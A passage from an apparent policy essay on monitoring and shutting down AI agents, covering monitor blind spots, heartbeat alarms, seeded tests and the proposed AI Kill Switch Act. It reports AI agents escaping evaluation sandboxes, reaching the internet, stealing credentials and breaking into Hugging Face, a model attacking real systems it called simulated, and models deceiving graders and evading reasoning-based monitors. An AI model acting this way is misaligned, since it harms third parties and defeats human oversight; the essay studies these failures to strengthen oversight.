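A different monitor is more promising because it may have different blind spots. METR recommends using several different AI models for important reviews, partly so that it matters less if one model misses something. Anthropic's tests of its newer monitors on its own incidents support this. Monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated, but they caught the others. Anthropic reports that its hacking classifiers would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, and that its live blocking monitors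 also caught the behaviour reliably. Three incidents is a small sample, and the company already knew about them when it ran these tests, but the results show one monitor catching what another missed.

### Alerts that never arrive

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from its main database on 31 January 2017. It permanently lost more than six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017).

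The company had a program that made regular backups and sent an email whenever one failed. According to the software engineer Voss, a software upgrade had broken the backups, and the emails should have revealed this on the first day. But an unrelated change to the company's email security caused the receiving server to reject them. Staff saw no failure messages for months, so they had no reason to suspect a problem. The most recent usable copy of the database was one an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier for other work.

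Any alarm that reports only failures is also silent when it has stopped working. Brent Ozar's *SQL Server DBA’s Guide to the Gitlab Outage* describes database administrators who take an absence of emails as good news after their monitoring has stopped. It also describes administrators who send all monitoring emails to a folder and skim it now and then, so they may miss even an alert that is delivered.

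A heartbeat is a regular "still working" message that the monitor sends to a separate system, which alerts staff when the messages stop. The design resembles a tank valve that closes when it loses power. If a monitor crashes silently once a month and somebody checks it once a week, each crash goes unnoticed for an average of 3.5 days, which adds up to about 11.5% of the year. An alarm after three minutes of silence cuts the unnoticed downtime to 36 minutes a year, though repairs add to the total downtime.

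A bare heartbeat shows only that a program can still send messages. A monitor that is reading empty logs can keep sending heartbeats. A better heartbeat includes the number of sessions the monitor has read since its previous heartbeat. The receiving system compares this number with an independent count of the sessions that ran. If 800 sessions ran and the monitor read none, staff get an alert even though the monitor has not crashed.

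The heartbeat alarm also needs its own route to staff. At GitLab, a "backup failed" email and a "no heartbeat" email could both have been rejected if they were sent through the same server. A phone call through another company's service would have avoided that fault, but somebody would still have to test it.

### OpenAI's alerts before and after the break-in

OpenAI's August report describes several occasions when staff knew something was wrong with the agents before linking them to the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the activity went through a server that supplied the agents with software packages and that they also used as a message board.

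| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool flags a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that stopping is not required |
| 5 July | An alert follows a server failure caused by heavy agent activity | Staff find that agents have taken control of the server, take it offline and fix known weaknesses. Hacking evaluations resume on 7 July |
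| 19 July | The security tool flags unusual use of identity services | Responders begin stopping runs five and a half hours later |

On 27 June the monitoring covered the network, detected unusual activity and alerted responders, who correctly identified the evaluation behind it. The failure was in the decision that followed. Two weeks later, agents began to break into Hugging Face.

The responders knew that the agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network, which was a good reason to stop the evaluation until somebody could explain it. The staff's decision is still understandable, because the evaluation was supposed to make agents attack things and a network scan may have looked like normal work.

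Staff treated the event as a compromised server. On 5 July they rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but the agents looked for another way out and had reached the internet again by early on 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

None of these alerts reported the break-in itself, which took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert about its own systems.

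### An hour before the stop begins

OpenAI's new rule allows 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to rule out a false alarm, so an hour can pass before anyone has to order a pause. The hour does not include any delay before the monitor flags the harmful action, and only the most serious alerts page people around the clock.

A one-hour deadline for ordering a pause would have helped a great deal on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so staff would have had until 13:03. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from an OpenAI storage service, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

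The one-hour limit would have been too long at one point in the Hugging Face attack. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents first made a Hugging Face server reveal its internal settings. At 05:04, 26 minutes later, they posted working credentials from that server on their message board. The one-hour limit could have prevented the posting only if a monitor had flagged earlier activity.

OpenAI claims in the August report that its current monitor, had it been running, would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". That is plausible, since agents had been getting around network controls for days. But this is a retrospective claim about a monitor that OpenAI built or adjusted after learning what had happened, and the report does not give the number of false alarms the monitor would have raised on ordinary research work.

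A live test would also show whether the monitor is connected to the right jobs, keeps up with them, and alerts a person who then stops the activity. The June alert reached people, but the evaluation continued. The new rule is a real improvement because staff now need a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. However, responders in June thought they had an explanation for the scan, and they might still have closed the alert as false under this rule. The alert also might not have counted as serious enough to page anyone.

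### Seeded test cases and automated probes

A company can test the whole path from detection to pause with a seeded test case, a harmless example that staff plant where the monitor should find it. For example, a simple script could run as an ordinary research job and produce the log of an agent that tries to open a folder marked "confidential", which holds nothing of value, and then copies its contents. A coordinator knows the time of the test and the job number, but the people on call do not. The coordinator records when the monitor flags the job, when somebody receives the alert and when that person orders a pause.

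The results show at which stage cases are lost. Suppose a company plants 60 different cases over three months. The monitor flags 54, alerts for 52 reach a person, and 45 lead to a pause in time, an overall success rate of 75%. Six cases are lost at recognition, two at delivery, and seven at the human response, so a better monitor alone would not be enough. Even if all 60 had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 5%.

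Planting a problem in the log file is easier than planting one in the job, but it would not show whether the monitor receives logs from real jobs. Similarly, lifting a float with a rod does not show whether rising petrol would lift it. The log-only test is still useful alongside a full drill because it can run every few minutes, while a full drill interrupts people.

Seeded cases also keep reviewers alert. Anthropic found that review appears to be weak when employees approve an agent's commands by hand. The company thinks this is probably because almost every command is harmless, so users become less careful. A reviewer who sees several seeded cases a month has more reason to read closely, and the company can measure how many that reviewer catches.

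Seeded tests may lead staff to dismiss real alerts as tests. Staff should therefore treat every alert as real until the coordinator tells them it was a test, which should happen only after they have acted. Developers may also tune the monitor until it recognises the seeded cases and little else. METR recommends setting aside some methods of testing a model's behaviour and never using them to improve the model. The same precaution would work for seeded cases.

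Outsiders who attack a monitoring system can find weaknesses that no one thought to test for. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched.

An automated probe tests a barrier instead of a monitor. It regularly tries something that should be impossible, such as opening a network connection from an isolated machine, and raises an alarm if the attempt succeeds. OpenAI is adding automated probes and also tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate job should touch. Anthropic already runs similar tests on some infrastructure, such as checking that two machines cannot exchange data when they shouldn't be able to.

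A probe of this kind might have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. According to its instructions, each model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and nobody noticed from January to July. It would have taken almost no effort to have a small program in the same environment try to load a harmless web page before each evaluation and cancel the run if the page loaded.

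Network logs could also have revealed the error if someone had read them. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR treats this as a major weakness in Anthropic's evidence that the model has no dangerous goals. METR expects models to recognise many test scenarios as artificial, so good behaviour in them is not very informative unless researchers also measure how often the model noticed.

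This problem affects monitor tests less when they use recorded sessions, because the recording already contains the harmful action and the test doesn't depend on deceiving the monitored model. But the monitor is often an AI model too, and it may treat an artificial session differently from a real one. Anthropic looked for a related problem by making a model the monitor and giving it reasons to overlook another copy's misbehaviour. It found nothing concerning, but the samples were small and another Claude model did most of the grading. METR does not find such tests very informative.

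Edited real sessions are the best available test material, because everything except the planted action is genuine. A company could also measure how artificial its test sessions look by showing a separate AI model pairs of sessions, one test and one real, and asking which is the test. If the model picks correctly in about half of 200 pairs, it is only guessing, but if it picks correctly in 180, the monitor's detection rate on the test sessions may not apply to real work.

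In Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake, repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When researchers later recreated the situation in an actual simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems. That caution is justified, because a model willing to attack a simulation may also attack a real system that it has mistaken for one.

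A model's written reasoning is useful to monitors but incomplete. OpenAI found that the models in its July incident were very explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive automated graders. But Anthropic warns that models do not always write down everything relevant to their decisions, and preliminary METR results suggest that some recent models can sometimes avoid detection when they work without written reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could therefore become less effective with a new model, even if the monitor's own code stays the same.

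A company can check how much its monitor relies on the model's written reasoning by running the monitor on the same seeded cases twice, once with the reasoning included and once with only the actions. If detection falls from 90% to 40% without the reasoning, the monitor depends heavily on what the model writes there. The company should repeat the comparison on sessions from each new model before relying on a detection rate measured with an older one.

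## What rules and audits require to be demonstrated

A law on AI shutdown can require a company to have a way to stop its system, to test that method periodically, and to show the results to someone independent. If the law imposes only the first requirement, a company whose stop command broke months ago is violating it, but neither the company nor the regulator is likely to know.

### How nuclear and process plants meet the testing duties

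An American reactor's licence sets the longest time allowed between tests of its safety systems. The operator can't extend that time on its own, so Hope Creek needed a licence amendment to move some tests from 18 months to 24. After Salem, the NRC also made owners justify their test intervals with reliability calculations. NRC inspectors also check how staff carry out the tests and have cited plants for greasing valves before timing them.

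Process plants have more freedom because IEC 61511 requires periodic proof tests but leaves each company to calculate the interval from the probability of failure on demand it must achieve. In Britain, HSE inspectors have guidance on what makes a good proof test and can challenge a weak one. Norway's offshore operators must report their test results to Havtil, which publishes the totals, and outsiders can use these to compare failure rates.

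Meeting these duties doesn't guarantee that a system works. Buncefield's high-level switch passed its tests even though the test lever left it disabled. But the tests at least followed a procedure that an inspector could criticise.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create the first duty for large American AI companies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to make rules requiring these companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

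1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access.
3. Suspend access for an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down". It lists stopping inference separately, so a shutdown presumably means something more, such as locking the weights. It can't mean deleting them, since a company that receives an emergency order has to preserve them. DHS would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, up to three months after the binding rules are due. Companies might therefore have to maintain a shutdown capability before anyone has explained what qualifies.

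The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) also lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the abilities that developers must have. The bill itself only requires DHS to consider throttling, as one of several graduated measures, when it writes the rules, so DHS could leave it out.

### The audit after an emergency order

DHS could order a company to take any of the four actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch of its own, so the company would have to carry out the order.

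The company would then confirm to DHS that it had done so, and DHS would have to verify this through an audit, telemetry (operating data from the system), an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is the bill's best provision for testing. An independent check like this might have led to earlier discovery of the checkpoint that OpenAI missed in July.

But the audit happens only after a real emergency, like a petrol tank inspector first checking whether the valve closed after an overfill. The bill sets no deadline for the audit, and the duty to carry one out begins with the company's confirmation. If the company never confirms, DHS can still open an investigation, but it doesn't have to under the bill.

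As introduced, the bill requires no periodic test. The word "maintain" arguably implies testing, because a company can hardly know it has maintained an ability it never uses. DHS might adopt that reading in its rules, but it would be safer for Congress to write the test into the bill, since a company could reasonably reply that the text provides for audits after an order but not for drills before one. DHS could not use its emergency power to run a drill either, because that power applies only after an incident.

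The reporting duty has a similar gap. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but the definition excludes anything during "structured testing". If half of a company's jobs kept running during a drill, the company would not have to report it. An ordinary fault during a real stop, such as a missing permission, might not count either, because it involved no sabotage.

### Thirty days from discovery

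A violation could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. However, a violation that results from a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it.

The clause lets companies repair a fault within 30 days without a fine, because fining them for every fault they found would give them a strong motive not to look. But the 30 days begin only when someone discovers the defect. Suppose a software update breaks the stop command at two companies on 1 March. The first tests monthly, finds the fault on 31 March and has until 30 April to fix it. The second never tests, and discovers the fault only when DHS orders a shutdown 18 months later. On a literal reading, the second company also gets 30 days from that point, although it left the public unprotected for far longer.

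The clause applies to the whole section of law, including the part on emergency orders. A company that couldn't obey an order because of a defect might therefore argue that it owed nothing for the first 30 days, when the penalties could otherwise reach $600 million. DHS would no doubt answer that disobeying the order is a separate violation, whatever the cause, and the bill doesn't settle the question.

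In the earlier example of a stop command that weekly updates occasionally break, the chance that the command is broken is about 23% after a year without a test and about 41% after two years. With monthly tests, the average chance is about 1.1%, but repairs that each took the full 30 days allowed would raise it to about 3.2%. Most of the remaining risk would then come from the time allowed for repairs. The NRC's limit for a plant with one of its two emergency feedwater lines blocked was 72 hours.

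Congress could fix most of this with a small change. It could require a test at set intervals, treat a missed test as a violation, and keep the 30 days (or fewer) for faults that a test reveals. Companies would then have a reason to test their systems without fearing what they might find.

### Whether the bill would have applied in July

Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the break-in at Hugging Face, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not cover that incident. The break-in began in an internal evaluation, and the bill only covers incidents that occur outside structured testing. The model was also unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties.

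DHS may be able to overcome the first obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as testing "in a controlled environment". Agents that have escaped to the internet are no longer in one, so DHS could argue that the exclusion ended when they got out. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have relied on that phrase instead. The second obstacle is harder to overcome, because a research prototype with no customers earns nothing. The bill would do more good if it covered every sufficiently large model that a company runs, since companies use the most capable models internally before anyone can buy them.

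On 26 November 2026 the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security, with no sign of an amendment. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted it passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January. If it isn't, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu was also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, where a periodic test might fit better.

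### Europe, the states and the White House

Other rules come at shutdown from different directions, and none of them clearly requires a repeated live test.

| Rule | Main demand | Does anyone have to operate the shutdown path? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Maintain the ability to stop | Only under an emergency order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that a person can stop them | Article 14 sets no interval for doing so |
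| California SB 53 | Publish a framework for handling critical incidents | Publishing a framework doesn't involve a stop |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | Only if the audit includes it |
| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls and outside auditors | Only if an auditor asks and the company agrees |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the closest of these rules to the emergency stop on a factory machine. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Systems mostly count as high-risk because of how they are used, for example in recruitment. A button that stops one employer's screening software does not stop other copies of the underlying model. The Act separately requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market, so a developer may well try the button then, but a later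 update could stop the button from working.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July also postponed this duty, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Technical standards could still specify how to test a stop function. The European Commission requested standards on the high-risk rules in 2021, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describes the drafting as behind schedule.

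Illinois comes closest to the third duty because its audits are independent, but their value for shutdown depends on what the auditor has to do. Reading the shutdown procedure and interviewing its owner shows only that a procedure exists. The auditor can check whether it works on a sample of running jobs by picking 20 and watching staff stop them, which adds perhaps a day to the visit.

Federal law could also limit states' power to require audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

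President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the recent record of voluntary promises is poor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The institute gave its highest grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

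### What five developers have published

Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices in AI development, has examined what companies disclose about losing control of a model. Inc. Russia reports that Guidelight scored Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on their logging and monitoring, on whether they stop a system after repeated violations, on their use of independent auditors, and on whether they have a containment plan. Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, written in advance, that sets out whose access to revoke, who may keep working with the model and when to shut it down completely. OpenAI scored best, and Anthropic and Meta scored worst. Most of the five had neither published nor demonstrated a containment plan.

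Guidelight counted only public evidence, so a company with a low score may have a plan that it keeps private. Google told reporters that the assessment missed some of its safety measures, but didn't answer when they asked whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI said that it has a procedure for restricting access, pausing workloads and shutting down a model, and that it has used the procedure in practice.

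The scores measure openness fairly well but poorly indicate whether a stop would work. OpenAI came first despite its incomplete shutdown in July, which outsiders know about because the company published it. A competitor that published nothing may have done better or much worse. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was surprised at how little the companies disclose about their response to a serious loss of control.

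### Should live tests be mandatory?

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act mostly argue for the ability to shut systems down, but their reasons support testing at least as well. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI complains that no law guarantees that companies "can actually shut a system down". Requiring companies to maintain a switch doesn't guarantee this either, unless someone tests the switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to brakes, which let cars go fast. Many countries require regular brake inspections, and few drivers would rely on the manufacturer's assurance that the brakes worked when the car was new.

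A mandate would also remove a disadvantage that careful companies face. A company that runs an honest drill pays for it and may find something embarrassing, while a rival that runs none can go on claiming that its shutdown works. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, rightly asks companies how long it would take to replace every password and key, and when they last did so "for real rather than on paper".

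The most obvious objection to mandatory shutdown tests is that they disrupt service. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises continuity concerns for businesses that depend on these models, and the bill directs DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. A compulsory annual shutdown of every customer service would be a bad rule. But the risk of disruption is also a reason to rehearse, because if DHS ever orders a shutdown, hospitals and banks will have to switch to a backup system or an earlier model within hours. A planned test of one region would show whether they can do that.

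A more serious difficulty is that a detailed public account of how a company stops its models could help an intruder, or a model, avoid being stopped. A company may also face false advertising claims if it makes very specific public promises about containment and then breaks them, according to Lily Li, a lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law. A company could avoid both problems by showing its results to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them. The Kill Switch Act would allow this by exempting nonpublic information that companies submit to DHS from freedom-of-information laws.

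Complete confidentiality goes too far, however. Under the bill, DHS would have to report to Congress on an incident, the actions it ordered and the company concerned, but the report wouldn't have to include the result of the audit. The public might never learn that a shutdown had failed. Norway publishes how many shutdown valves failed their tests without revealing how to sabotage one. AI companies could similarly publish how many jobs were in a drill, how many stopped and how long this took.

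The hardest objection to answer is that companies would learn to pass the test. They could choose the easiest jobs, warn the staff on call and correct the list of running copies the night before, much as a plant might grease a valve just before testing it. Models may adapt too. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and learn to recognise them.

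It matters less if a model recognises a shutdown drill than if it recognises a test of its behaviour, because a stop that cuts off the inference engine doesn't need the model's cooperation. Recognition could still matter if the model would have copied itself elsewhere first had it not recognised the drill, and a drill with harmless jobs can't reveal that. Staff expecting a drill are a more common problem, which a regulator can address by choosing the date and the jobs itself.

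Shutdown drills require inspectors with enough skill and access. Axios reports that outside evaluators often share a single rate-limited connection to a model and run out of time before its release. Inspecting a drill takes more access than that, including a view of the company's clusters and network traffic. If a regulator has only a few people able to do this work, it would learn more from a handful of unannounced drills than from a certificate from every company.

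If companies were fined whenever a drill failed, they would have an incentive to design drills that can't fail. It would be better to fine them for skipping a drill, hiding a result or leaving a known fault unrepaired, and to treat a failed drill as useful information about an existing fault.
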